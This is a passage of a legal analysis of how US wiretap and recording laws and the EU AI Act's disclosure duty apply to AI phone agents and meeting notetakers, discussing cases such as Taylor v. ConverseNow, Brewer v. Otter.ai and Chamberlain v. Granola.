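Two older California cases show why it matters whether a vendor is part of the conversation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California discusses both in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a case about an agent that takes pizza orders. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the defendant taped his phone call with the plaintiff and later played the tape to other people. The court held that this did not violate section 631, because each participant in a conversation always knows that the other is listening.

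In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone secretly listen to her phone call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court allowed his claim. The court distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and relaying it live to an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine. Under the federal Act, the woman's consent would probably have protected the listener.

The law is harder on a hidden listener than on someone who plays a tape to a roomful of people, though the tape may well do more damage. The best justification is that people decide what to say according to who they think is there. Ana can consider whether to trust the repair firm with her door code, though she may misjudge it and the firm may gossip. She can't make that judgment about a listener she doesn't know is there. In terms of contextual integrity, that listener is a recipient she didn't have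 in mind, even if the information goes no further.

This justification applies to an AI vendor only if the vendor is a listener. The recorder in *Rogers* also captured every word, but nobody would say its manufacturer eavesdropped. Vendors argue that they only supply a more elaborate recorder.

### The extension and capability tests

*Graham v. Noom* (2021) is the main precedent in vendors' favor. FullStory supplied Noom with software that could replay the keystrokes, clicks and scrolling of visitors to Noom's website. The plaintiffs did not allege that FullStory itself used the data, so the court treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, comparable to the tape recorder in *Rogers*. Under this *extension test*, a vendor that only serves its client shares the client's status as a participant.

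In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge concluded that the vendor of similar software was a third party. The judge applied a *capability test*, under which a vendor is a third party if it can use the recordings for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The judge reasoned that a separate clause of section 631 already penalises the use of intercepted information, and that this clause would be redundant if a vendor had to use the information to count as an interceptor. The judge also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not considered what the listener intended to do with what she heard.

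The point about the separate clause is persuasive, but the one about *Ribas* goes too far. If the listener's intentions don't matter, it is hard to see why her capabilities should, and any separate company on the line would then be a third party. Some courts take that position, but the Northern District of California called it "less helpful" in *Taylor*.

A vendor's ability to reuse calls is perhaps best understood as a rough test for telling a listener from a tool. The test may be too broad, because a vendor that stores calls on its own servers can nearly always reuse them. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), the court let a claim proceed partly because nothing showed that Amazon's call-centre service was incapable of using the data for another purpose. Few vendors could show that, and a contract that forbids reuse doesn't make a vendor's systems incapable of it.

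Courts that apply the test expect plaintiffs to provide some detail. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the judge at first found the allegations about the company's capabilities insufficient. The plaintiffs then added details of how Salesforce used customers' chats to train its AI models, and the judge accepted that Salesforce was a third party.

The extension test creates a different problem for callers, who have to allege that the vendor used their words for its own purposes even though they can't see inside its systems. Plaintiffs therefore search vendors' privacy policies and advertising for admissions, which makes a company that describes its training openly easier to sue than one that doesn't.

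### Taylor v. ConverseNow

ConverseNow sells restaurants an AI system that answers the phone and takes orders. It operates in more than a thousand stores in 43 states and processes millions of conversations a month. According to her complaint, Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She ordered a delivery and gave her name, address and credit card details. She did not know that the call was going to ConverseNow's servers. ConverseNow's staff may listen in to help with complicated orders and teach the system to handle similar ones. The company's privacy policy allowed it to use the information to improve its products, services and advertisements.

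ConverseNow argued both that it was only a tool of Domino's and that it was itself a party to the conversation, because callers never reached Domino's. These arguments are hard to reconcile. Judge Susan Illston rejected both in August 2025. She adopted the capability test and found that ConverseNow was a third party because it could use details of the call for its own purposes. She also noted that Taylor had called Domino's and thought she was talking to Domino's, when ConverseNow had redirected the call.

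Taylor heard the voice but did not know that it belonged to another company, which wanted her words for its own product development. ConverseNow was as unannounced to her as the listener in *Ribas*, so it can be called an eavesdropper even though it was the only voice on the other end of the line.

The ruling still has a gap, because it is hard to say whose conversation ConverseNow intercepted if nobody at Domino's took part. Judge Illston relied on what the caller believed, but under the federal Act, anyone who takes part in a call is a party to it, even if the caller meant to reach someone else. The Illinois court traces that rule to a 1964 appeals decision, *United States v. Pasha*. ConverseNow's argument might therefore have succeeded against a federal claim, which Taylor did not bring.

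Taylor also sued under section 632, so the court had to decide whether a pizza order can be confidential. ConverseNow argued that there is no privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Taylor relied on her address and card details, and the judge held that sharing personal and financial information was enough at this stage. She said a case against Home Depot was different because the customer had used an online chat only to ask about products and orders. Under this approach, two callers to the same restaurant can have different rights depending on what they say, and a vendor that records every call can't know in advance which calls will be confidential.

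### Google, Invoca and SoundHound

Six months before *Taylor*, Judge Rita Lin allowed a similar case, *Ambriz v. Google*, to continue. Google's contact centre product gives businesses a virtual agent that talks to callers or assists human staff. According to Top Class Actions (2025), the plaintiffs called companies such as Verizon and Home Depot, and say nobody told them Google was transcribing and analysing the calls.

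Judge Lin had dismissed an earlier version of the complaint because CIPA exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google was helping Verizon serve its customers, as ClassAction.org's *Google’s Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent* explains. She let the amended complaint proceed in February 2025. Following *Javier*, she held that Google's capability to use the calls for its own benefit was enough, according to Goodwin (2025). She also refused to limit section 631 to landlines, since so many people now use smartphones, as MLex's *Google fails to dismiss amended claims in US wiretap case* (2025) reports.

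Invoca's software records callers' conversations with Invoca's business clients and turns them into searchable transcripts, reports and dashboards, but it doesn't talk to the callers itself. In November 2025 a federal court in San Diego applied the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca* and refused to dismiss the claims, as Farley and Saladrigas (2026) report in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*. The complaint alleged that Invoca used the data for its own purposes, so the claims might also have survived under the extension test. The same is true of *Taylor*, so neither case shows how a court would treat a vendor that could reuse calls but never did.

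In July 2026 a woman who had phoned a Chipotle restaurant sued SoundHound, whose voice agent took her call. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, she alleges that the company transcribed the conversation, collected her name and card number, and kept the information to improve its models. She had heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but it did not mention SoundHound. Bleicher and Landis think she left out a federal claim to stay in state court, where it can be easier to show a right to sue. She also relies on section 632.7, so she may not need to argue about whether a food order is confidential.

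### Why the federal claim failed in Lisota

Megan Lisota called her dentist, Tru Family Dental, several times over two years to ask about appointments. Heartland Dental handled the practice's administration and used a phone system from RingCentral. According to her complaint, RingCentral's software transcribed and summarised calls as they happened and analysed callers' tone of voice to assess their emotions. Heartland used it to spot callers who had not booked an appointment so its staff could phone them back, typically within ten minutes. Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral under the federal Act and made no claim under state law.

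Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the case in January 2026 under the ordinary-course exception. Lisota argued that connecting a patient to a dentist doesn't require AI analysis. The judge replied that RingCentral also advertised an AI-powered platform with live transcripts and summaries, which it could not provide without listening to calls. The interception was therefore part of the service, even on the narrower reading of the exception.

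The judge took the same view of training. Lisota alleged that RingCentral used calls to improve its own products, and the judge held that this was at least "incidental" to the service. She contrasted this use with earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertising.

Lisota amended her complaint, and Judge Jenkins dismissed it again in July 2026, this time with prejudice, according to Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. Lisota therefore cannot bring the claim again in that court. She had argued that the exception would have no limit under the companies' reading. The judge answered that a limit plainly exists and that these facts were well within it, as Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

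Lisota's worry is reasonable, because if the ordinary course of business depends on what a provider advertises, a company can make more of its listening lawful by selling more analysis. The exception also covers only providers of a communication service, and Lisota accepted that RingCentral was one. A company that supplies only the language model behind an agent might not qualify.

Training on calls helped make ConverseNow a third party in California, but the Illinois court treated such training as a normal part of running a phone service. The rulings apply different statutes, so they do not contradict each other. Farley and Saladrigas expect future lawsuits to cluster in states where plaintiffs can also sue under a law like CIPA.

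Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which requires a concrete injury that a court can remedy. Judge Jenkins found that Lisota had it, because secret listening resembles intrusion upon seclusion, the long-recognised wrong of prying into someone's private affairs. Another federal court reached a different result in July 2026 in *Thele v. Google*, where the plaintiffs complained that Google had turned on Gemini features by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. As Bleicher and Landis describe the ruling, the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or explained how they had been concretely harmed. They also could not seek an injunction, because they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint. Ana would be in a better position on both points, because she can say exactly what the agent heard and has no setting to turn off.

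### Appeals and Senate Bill 690

Three Ninth Circuit decisions from 2025 address these questions, but none settles whether the extension test or the capability test applies to voice agents. In June the court dismissed a claim against Papa John's over software that recorded visits to its website. It held that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, according to the National Law Review. The holding helps deployers more than vendors, but a deployer might still be liable for helping a vendor eavesdrop, which the plaintiff had not alleged.

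In July, after the parties had gathered evidence, the court ruled for the shoe company Converse in *Gutierrez v. Converse*. The evidence showed at most that Converse's vendor could read customers' chat messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown 2025). Fisher Phillips concludes that capability alone is not enough, but this case was about the ability to read messages, whereas *Javier* concerns the ability to reuse them. The defence that worked for Converse would be difficult for the vendor of a voice agent, because the agent can't answer a caller without processing what she says.

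The third decision, in October, rejected wiretap claims against Gen Digital over its Avast browser software. The plaintiffs had described themselves as the company's users, so they could not also claim that the company was listening unannounced, according to Inside Class Actions (2025). That reasoning does not extend to someone who never signed up for the product.

California's appeals courts could settle the question, since federal judges generally follow them on the meaning of state law. But the Court of Appeal had not ruled on how CIPA applies to online technology when Bloomberg Government published *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground*. The article quotes federal judge Vince Chhabria, who urged the legislature to "bring CIPA into the modern age".

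The legislature has since changed very little that concerns agents. Earlier drafts of Senate Bill 690 would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from the most heavily litigated parts of CIPA, which could have covered a repair firm's phone agent. A California Assembly committee analysis (2026) called this "too blunt of a solution" and warned that it might shield genuine privacy violations. The final bill omits the exemption and leaves sections 631, 632 and 632.7 unchanged, according to Nixon Peabody (2026).

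Governor Newsom signed SB 690 on September 30, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), it ends private lawsuits over pen registers and trap and trace devices on websites and apps, and applies to many pending cases. These tools record where a communication comes from or goes, but not its content. People can still sue over recorded conversations. Newsom also asked the legislature to revisit other parts of CIPA. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, take this to mean section 631, and they expect plaintiffs to rely on that section more in the meantime.

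### Recording law elsewhere

Most US states follow the one-party rule, which requires only one participant's consent to record a conversation. About a dozen, including Pennsylvania, Florida and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. Canada's Criminal Code accepts the consent of one participant.

Germany is among the strictest countries. Section 201 of its Criminal Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, for anyone, including a participant, to record someone's non-public speech without authorisation. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines interception as making a communication available, during transmission, to someone other than the sender or intended recipient. A participant who tapes a call is therefore not intercepting it, but a vendor's role would raise much the same problem as in *Ribas*. Across the EU, data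 protection law also governs how a recording is handled afterwards.

### Ana's call under each rule

Suppose Ana lives in California and takes the call on her mobile phone. The agent says it is calling for the repair firm but mentions neither the vendor nor a recording. The likely result depends on whether the vendor trains its models on the calls.

| Rule | Vendor handles the call only for the firm | Vendor also trains on the call |
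|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Lawful, if the firm counts as a party and consents | Probably the same |
| Section 631, extension test | No violation, because the vendor is the firm's tool | The vendor is a third party |
| Section 631, capability test | The vendor is a third party if it could reuse the call | The vendor is a third party and may also be liable for the use |
| Section 632 | Violation if someone records the call and it was confidential | The same |
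| Section 632.7 | Violation if someone records the call | The same |

Training therefore matters mainly under section 631. If the vendor trains on the call, Ana has a good argument under either test, because the court in *Graham* relied on the fact that no one had alleged that FullStory itself used the data. If the vendor does not train, she needs a judge who applies the capability test. The vendor could then try to show that it cannot reuse calls, for instance because it deletes the audio immediately or only the firm holds the key to the stored files. A promise in its contract with the firm not to reuse calls might not be enough.

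Under section 632, the door code and the pregnancy seem closer to Taylor's card details than to a question about an order from Home Depot. Ana's request that the agent not write down "the last part" is evidence that she wanted it to stay private. The firm could reply that anyone who asks this must suspect that the other side is keeping a record. But someone can expect a dispatcher to jot down a time without expecting a recording of the whole call.

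Section 632.7 gives her the simplest claim, because she doesn't have to prove that the conversation was confidential or that the vendor is a third party. She could also bring it against the firm. If the software made a transcript without storing the audio, a court would first have to decide whether that counts as recording.

All of these claims would be much weaker if the agent had announced the recording and the vendor's role at the start and Ana had stayed on the line. Her later request might at most withdraw her consent for the rest of the call. Her neighbour has no claim under any of these rules, because they protect only the people in a conversation, not the people being discussed. The rules also don't limit how long the firm may keep the door code once it has lawfully heard it.

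## What meeting transcription tools have done

Ana could hear the agent that phoned her, but a meeting notetaker can record her silently. Whether she can see it or stop it depends mostly on how it gets the audio. Some notetakers send a bot into the meeting as an extra participant, and others capture the sound on the account holder's computer. Class actions against Otter.ai, over the first design, and Granola, over the second, are before the federal court for the Northern District of California. Neither case has reached a judgment on the facts, so claims about what the companies intended and what participants knew are still allegations. The evidence about product settings is firmer because the complaints quote the companies' own help pages and privacy policies.

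### A bot in the meeting or software on a laptop

Otter had more than 25 million users by 2025. An account holder links a calendar, and the Otter Notetaker then joins meetings on Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams and sends the audio to Otter's servers as people talk. According to the complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), the bot asks the host for permission to join and record if the host has no Otter account. It asks nobody else, and no other participant can turn it off. If the host has an account and has connected it to the meeting platform, the bot can join without anyone agreeing at that moment. Otter can email participants about the recording before a meeting, but account holders have to turn that setting on.

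The bot can also spread through an organisation. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), a law firm alert, describes how one click by an employee at sign-in can give Otter access to their calendar. The bot then joins every meeting in the calendar, including ones the employee has declined, and emails attendees the notes with a prompt to sign up. If an administrator later revokes access, Otter still has what it already captured.

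Granola transcribes meetings without adding a participant to the call. PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* reports that, according to the complaint, the software takes the user's voice from the microphone and everyone else's from the sound the computer plays. It sends both to a transcription company, which produces a live transcript. This works for practically any internet call, and Granola can also capture in-person conversations. Granola says it does not save the audio, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

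| | Otter's bot | Granola's software |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Anyone who looks at the participant list | The account holder, who can choose to show a notice |
| Who can stop it | The host | The account holder |
| Who receives the audio or the text | Otter, the account holder, often the other attendees | A transcription company, Granola, the account holder, anyone with whom the account holder shares the notes |

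Corporate lawyers have begun to remove AI notetakers before meetings start, according to a New York Times report cited in PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). A host can remove any bot that joins a meeting, whoever brought it. But Granola doesn't appear as a participant, so a host who wants an unrecorded conversation can only ask whether anyone is running it.

Still, seeing a bot does little to protect someone in Ana's position. Suppose her landlord invites her to a video call about the repair and she sees a notetaker in the participant list. She can tell that someone wants notes, but the bot's name doesn't show who will keep her words or for how long. To object, she would have to interrupt a meeting run by the person who decides whether to renew her lease.

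### Justin Brewer's Zoom call

On 24 February 2025, Justin Brewer was in a Zoom meeting where another participant was using Otter's notetaker. Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued Otter that August.

He alleges that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, as opposed to the account holder, would obtain and keep what he said, and that nobody told him Otter would train its models on it. He doesn't allege that he failed to notice the bot. Eliza Taylor made a similar complaint about the voice that took her pizza order. She too knew that something was listening, but not that another company wanted her words for its own use.

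Otter disclosed the training in its privacy policy. The September 2024 version, which Brewer quotes, says that Otter trains its AI on audio with identifying details removed and on transcripts that "may contain Personal Information". Under that policy, Otter asks for explicit permission only before people manually review a recording. But according to the complaint, the bot did not link to the policy when it joined a meeting, so a participant without an account would have had to look for it.

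The policy left consent to the account holder, who was told to get any necessary permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". This has some merit, since the account holder knows who is coming to the meeting and can ask them beforehand, and the maker of a tape recorder also leaves consent to the buyer. But Otter, unlike the maker of a tape recorder, gets a copy of the recording. A colleague who asks "do you mind if I record this?" is asking on her own behalf, and saying yes to her is hardly agreeing to Otter's training programme, which she may not know about either.

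Otter's policy set no date for deletion. The company would keep people's data "as long as necessary" for the purposes listed, or longer if the law required it. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) explains that a reader had to connect that clause with a separate passage that listed training as one of those purposes, and training has no real end date. Brewer calls this indefinite retention. The wording permits that but doesn't prove that Otter keeps everything forever.

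Otter also did not publicly describe how it removes identifying details from audio. Brewer alleges that the process leaves in confidential information and doesn't guarantee anonymity, but he pleads this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they expect to find the evidence later. Removing names would do little to protect a speaker who can be identified from the story he tells.

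Plaintiffs had filed three more suits by September 2025, and a judge combined them all in October, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Joins Cases Against Otter.ai Related To Notetaker App Privacy Concerns* (2025). According to ZwillGen, the combined complaint adds allegations that Otter takes screenshots of meetings and uses voiceprints to recognise speakers from one meeting to the next.

Brewer wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose conversations the notetaker had captured since August 2023, except account holders and the hosts who let it in, so the class was limited to people who had no agreement with Otter. He asked for damages and for an order that Otter destroy what it had unlawfully collected. The order would matter more to most non-users, since only it would deal with the recordings themselves.

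### The August 2026 ruling

Otter asked the court to dismiss the case on two main grounds, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). It argued that it isn't a third party because it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury concrete enough for a federal court. At the hearing on 3 August, Judge Eumi Lee said she was "not persuaded" by the second argument (Miller, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, 2026).

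Ten days later the judge rejected both arguments at this stage. She found that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent was a plausible injury, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The results below come from the most detailed account, *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* by O'Connell, a consultant to wealth management firms, and from the shorter ones.

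| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Continues | Otter may have acted for a wrongful purpose, in which case the account holder's consent would not protect it |
| California wiretap law (CIPA) | Continues for every California plaintiff | Otter plausibly used the conversations for its own purposes, so it may be a third party |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Continues | The allegations about voiceprints are sufficient for now |
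| Federal and California computer-access laws | Dismissed | The plaintiffs did not show a loss that these laws recognise |
| Invasion of privacy | Continues for one plaintiff only | That plaintiff described a call with a medical provider; the others said only that their calls were "sensitive" |

The computer-access claims were weak from the start. These laws mainly target hacking, and Otter's bot receives a meeting's audio without breaking into anyone's laptop. Brewer's original complaint had to allege that he and the rest of the class had together lost more than $5,000, the federal statute's minimum, and it counted their loss of privacy and of control over their data towards that sum. Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) gives a slightly different but compatible reason for the dismissal, that the plaintiffs had not adequately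 alleged unauthorised access.

The result on invasion of privacy is harder on non-users. The judge dismissed several plaintiffs' claims because they had not shown that they could reasonably expect privacy, and the word "sensitive" was too vague to show it. To show it, they would have to say more in a public court filing about what they had wanted to keep private. Ana would face the same choice. Her claim would probably fail if she described "a call about a repair". It might succeed if she described "a call in which I mentioned my pregnancy", but then everyone who read the complaint would learn about the pregnancy. The judge let the plaintiffs amend most of the claims she dismissed.

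Judge Lee was only ruling on a motion to dismiss, and none of Otter's customers was a defendant. O'Connell reads a good deal into her order when he writes that the court held that a notetaker vendor can be liable as an eavesdropper and that all-party consent laws also apply to its customers. Her reasoning on CIPA, as Baird Holm reports it, depends on the allegation that Otter kept conversations to develop its own models and services. A company that only transcribed meetings could still argue that it is just the host's tool.

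The potential damages may matter more than the precedent. Federal law allows up to $10,000 per violation or $100 a day, whichever is greater, and California law allows another $5,000. Otter reported annual revenue of about $100 million in March 2025, so a class of even a few thousand people would give it a strong reason to settle before a court decides who was right.

### Chamberlain v. Granola

Tarra Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, sued Granola on 30 July 2026, two weeks before the Otter ruling. According to Holland & Knight (2026), she alleges that its software intercepted her "Microsoft Teams and/or Zoom communications" without her knowledge. As the "and/or" suggests, people recorded by an invisible tool may find it hard to say when it happened, whereas Brewer could give a date.

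Her best evidence is Granola's advertising. The company's website told customers that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Granola also argued that the best assistant stays unannounced, because visible bots change how people behave, particularly in client conversations, interviews and early discussions.

Granola is probably right that people talk differently in front of a bot, and someone with a nervous interviewee or a hesitant client has a sensible reason to avoid one. But if people would say less when they knew about the transcript, they say more because they don't know about it. That is also the best objection to the hidden listener in *Ribas*, so using Granola's argument to defend secrecy comes close to conceding the plaintiff's point.

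Granola can post a message in the meeting chat when transcription begins and put a visible mark on the account holder's video, but both notices are off until the account holder turns them on. The company states that customers "remain responsible for determining what notice or consent is required". Otter's policy gives its account holders the same responsibility, but the arrangement suits Granola less well. Otter's account holders could at least expect the bot to prompt a question from somebody. If a Granola user forgets to mention the software with the notices off, nothing prompts the other participants to ask about it.

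The complaint also challenges Granola's training default. On the Free and Business plans, Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out in the settings. On a Business plan, each employee has to opt out separately because an administrator can't do it for the whole company. Opting out applies only from then on, and Granola says it "cannot guarantee" that it had not already used the data. Bleicher and Landis point out that participants without accounts have no way to opt out. They depend on the Granola user in the meeting to do it.

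According to the complaint, an account holder can create a link that lets anyone who has it read the notes and ask questions of a chatbot that draws on the transcript. If the account holder posts a summary to Slack, a workplace messaging service, it stays there even after they make the original note private. A preview of a public note can show the meeting's title, date and attendees to people who never click on it.

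Whether a tool saves the audio therefore matters less than it might seem. Granola can truthfully say that it keeps no recording, but the text still circulates, and text is easier to search and forward than audio. The software can also attach participants' display names to what they said, or guess the speaker from context and let the user correct the label. Keeping no audio removes one risk, since nobody can play back a person's voice, but it also removes the best way to check the transcript.

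Chamberlain makes seven claims, including intrusion, federal and California wiretapping, computer access and unjust enrichment. The federal wiretap claim would matter most to a nationwide class, but the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks it is vulnerable. Because the Granola user consented to the recording, Chamberlain has to rely on an exception to the consent rule for recordings made for a criminal or tortious purpose. The Ninth Circuit has read that exception to require some purpose beyond the recording itself, and most of the wrongs she alleges consist only of the act of recording.

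Training may give her a way around this. Brewer's complaint treats using people's words to build a commercial product as a separate wrong from capturing them, and Judge Lee found it plausible that Otter had a wrongful purpose. Barnes & Thornburg wrote the day before that ruling. The Granola case is before a different judge, who need not follow Judge Lee's ruling, but the federal claim now looks less fragile. It is still odd to say that a user who switched on a notetaker to remember what a client wanted was acting for a tortious purpose, so the theory works better if the relevant purpose is Granola's.

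If the federal claim fails, Chamberlain, a Florida resident, would be left with claims that rest mostly on California law, and Barnes & Thornburg expect her to have a much harder time representing people across the country. Florida has its own all-party consent law, but none of her seven claims relies on it. Granola had not yet answered the complaint when these accounts of the case appeared, so their picture of its position comes mainly from marketing and policy documents that Chamberlain chose to quote.

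### Two incidents

In September 2024, an Otter transcription bot recorded doctors at an Ontario hospital discussing seven patients. A physician who had left the hospital in 2023 was still on the invitation list for its virtual liver-disease rounds, under a personal email address. When he installed Otter, the bot found the meeting in his calendar and joined without him. It then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital reported the incident to the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner.

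This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The hospital had not cleaned up an invitation list, and the physician had probably not thought about an old recurring meeting when he linked his calendar. The bot was presumably visible among the participants, but it stayed long enough to collect the material for its summary. In a large recurring meeting, an unfamiliar name is easy to overlook or to mistake for something the hospital had arranged. Like Ana's neighbour, the patients weren't in the meeting, so an announcement to everyone present would not have reached them.

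The second account comes from Alex Bilzerian, an engineer who had been on a Zoom call with venture capital investors. He wrote on X that Otter emailed him the transcript afterwards, including hours of the investors discussing confidential details of their business after he had left. He told the Washington Post that the investors apologised but he called off the deal anyway. The account is his alone and he didn't name the firm, but he was describing an email he had received himself, and the disclosure happened in the same way as in the Ontario case.

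In this case, the notetaker exposed its own users. They knew about the bot at the start of the call but evidently forgot it after their guest left. Otter responded to such complaints by saying that users control their sharing settings, which is true but would not have helped anyone who didn't know the bot was still there.

Automatic sharing is hard to judge because it can also benefit non-users. An emailed transcript may be the only way Ana learns what a notetaker wrote about her, and it gives her a chance to correct mistakes. If the tool had sent notes only to its account holder, 64 of the 65 recipients would not have received the Ontario transcript, but the hospital might never have learned that it existed. An invitation list doesn't reliably show who heard a conversation. Sending each person notes only for the part of the meeting they attended would have prevented most of the damage in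 both cases.

### What the tools keep and who can switch them off

Otter's policy, quoted above, had no fixed period for deletion. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Teams gave new meeting recordings a default expiry of 120 days, which administrators could change. This doesn't protect a non-user if someone downloads the file before then, but most meetings are forgotten, and an expiry date deletes their recordings without anyone having to act.

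Granola doesn't save audio, but by default it trains AI models on what people say in meetings. That default matters more than any deletion date, because the company acknowledges that it can't pick out one person's data from a model it has already trained. Otter also trains on conversations. Zoom has said since August 2023 that it does not train AI models on its customers' audio, video or chats. The complaint against Granola mentions one rival that pledges never to train on recordings or transcripts, and another that tells participants by default when a meeting is being recorded. The plaintiff picked these examples to make Granola look bad, but they show that companies can sell notetakers without training on meetings, and can notify participants by default.

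Granola's default covers the Free and Business plans, so whether the words of a non-user like Ana help to train a model depends on which plan somebody else has chosen.

Products differ most in who can stop them. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes that some let only the host or subscriber manage the notetaker, while others let every participant pause or stop it. Otter and Granola limit control to the host or subscriber. In Teams, everyone sees a notice when recording starts, but a guest from outside the organisation can't stop the recording. Read.ai lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording, with or without an account, according to its support page, which is cited in Brewer's complaint.

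Read.ai's rule comes closest to treating the people in a meeting as equals, but it also lets one person end a record that everyone else wanted, possibly for a bad reason. A manager could use it to stop the notetaker before making a threat. Stopping the notetaker partway through also doesn't settle what happens to the part already recorded, which may be the part that someone objected to.

A participant who only wants to protect one remark needs a way to pause transcription rather than end it. A pause control that everyone in the meeting can use does roughly what a human secretary does by putting down the pen for a minute. Brewer would have had to ask the host to pause Otter, and to pause Granola he would first have had to know it was running.

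### Why people want the transcript

The problem is difficult because notetakers are useful. They let people listen instead of typing, and someone who missed the meeting can find out what the others agreed. O'Connell warns about the tools but doesn't tell firms to give them up, and he says firms that use them well are gaining a real advantage in capacity. He advises such firms for a living, which may bias his view, but the growth in users also suggests that the tools are useful.

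Some people can take part in a meeting only if it is transcribed. A deaf employee can follow a fast discussion from live text when no interpreter is available. Someone with an attention disorder or an injured hand may be unable to take notes and listen at the same time, and a person working in a second language can reread a sentence that went by too quickly. US disability regulations list notetakers and real-time computer-aided transcription among the aids a business may have to provide for people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

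The best argument against letting every participant veto transcription is that a colleague who switched off the transcript because he dislikes being recorded could shut out a deaf person who needs it. That need is also an argument for invisible software, because people may ask who brought a visible bot, and an honest answer may force someone to reveal a disability to the whole room. A notice that software is transcribing the meeting can avoid this if it doesn't identify who needs the transcript, so it is better sent by the host than under the account holder's name.

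The needs of disabled participants also don't justify everything the tools keep. A deaf participant needs the words on the screen while people are speaking, and live captions can provide this without saving a transcript. Someone with a poor memory needs the record afterwards, perhaps for months. But neither needs the vendor to train on the transcript, or the twelve people who have left the hospital to get a copy.

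## Telling people, asking them, and answering their requests

Most people who have sued over agents and notetakers complain that they weren't told enough. Some say they got no notice at all. Others, like the woman who phoned Chipotle, heard a notice but say it left out what mattered. Telling people costs less than redesigning a product, and many lawmakers have started with that. But a notice helps Ana only if it includes the facts she would act on and she has some choice besides accepting.

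### What a spoken notice can include

"This call will be recorded" conveys one fact. The repair firm's agent could tell Ana at least five.

| Fact | What Ana could do with it | Does "this call will be recorded" convey it? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Ask for a person | No |
| Someone is recording | Keep private matters out of the call, or decline | Yes |
| A vendor receives the audio | Ask who it is and how to reach it | No |
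| How long the recording lasts | Judge the risk of giving a door code | No |
| Whether it trains AI models | Refuse a use that has nothing to do with the repair | No |

The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* relies on these gaps. According to Bleicher and Landis, she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company says it uses conversations to improve its services and shares some information with data partners. Farley and Saladrigas also think the stock phrase may not be enough when a third party analyses the call live without telling the caller.

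Few callers would guess from the word "recorded" that their order might help to train a model. SoundHound could reply that companies have long hired other firms to store their recordings without naming them to callers. That is a fair answer about storage, but it doesn't cover training.

### The EU's duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The provider is the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, which on Ana's call would normally be the vendor, not the repair firm. This disclosure duty had no grace period, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, although some older systems had until 2 December to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.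 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

In July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on what the duty means for agents. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. On the phone, it should do this in words at the start, because a tone alone isn't enough. A clause in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough either. The provider must also make sure that the agent discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. One clear notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those with vulnerable people or about health or insurance.

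The Commission would limit the exception for obvious cases to situations with almost no doubt, and points out that people who know AI agents exist may still not recognise one when they meet it.

The Act's text mentions only the AI disclosure. The duty to name the firm behind the call comes from the Commission's interpretation, which courts don't have to follow. The firm's name may be more useful to Ana than the AI disclosure, because with it she knows whom to ask about the recording.

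People who have an agent make a private call, such as booking a restaurant table, have no duties as deployers, since the Act exempts purely personal use. The provider still has to build in the disclosure, so whoever answers at the restaurant should hear it.

Silent notetakers fall outside Article 50(1), which covers only systems capable of a two-way exchange. The guidelines' examples of what it doesn't cover include automated transcription tools and transcribing customers' calls to analyse their behaviour. Ana would therefore learn that the agent phoning her is an AI, but Article 50(1) would not entitle her to know that software was transcribing her call with a human dispatcher. Article 50(3) separately requires deployers to inform people exposed to emotion recognition. If Megan Lisota had phoned a dentist in the EU, someone would probably have had to tell her that software was judging her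 emotions from her tone of voice, though not for what purpose.

Nothing in these duties concerns recording, retention or training, which in the EU are matters for data protection law.

### American disclosure rules

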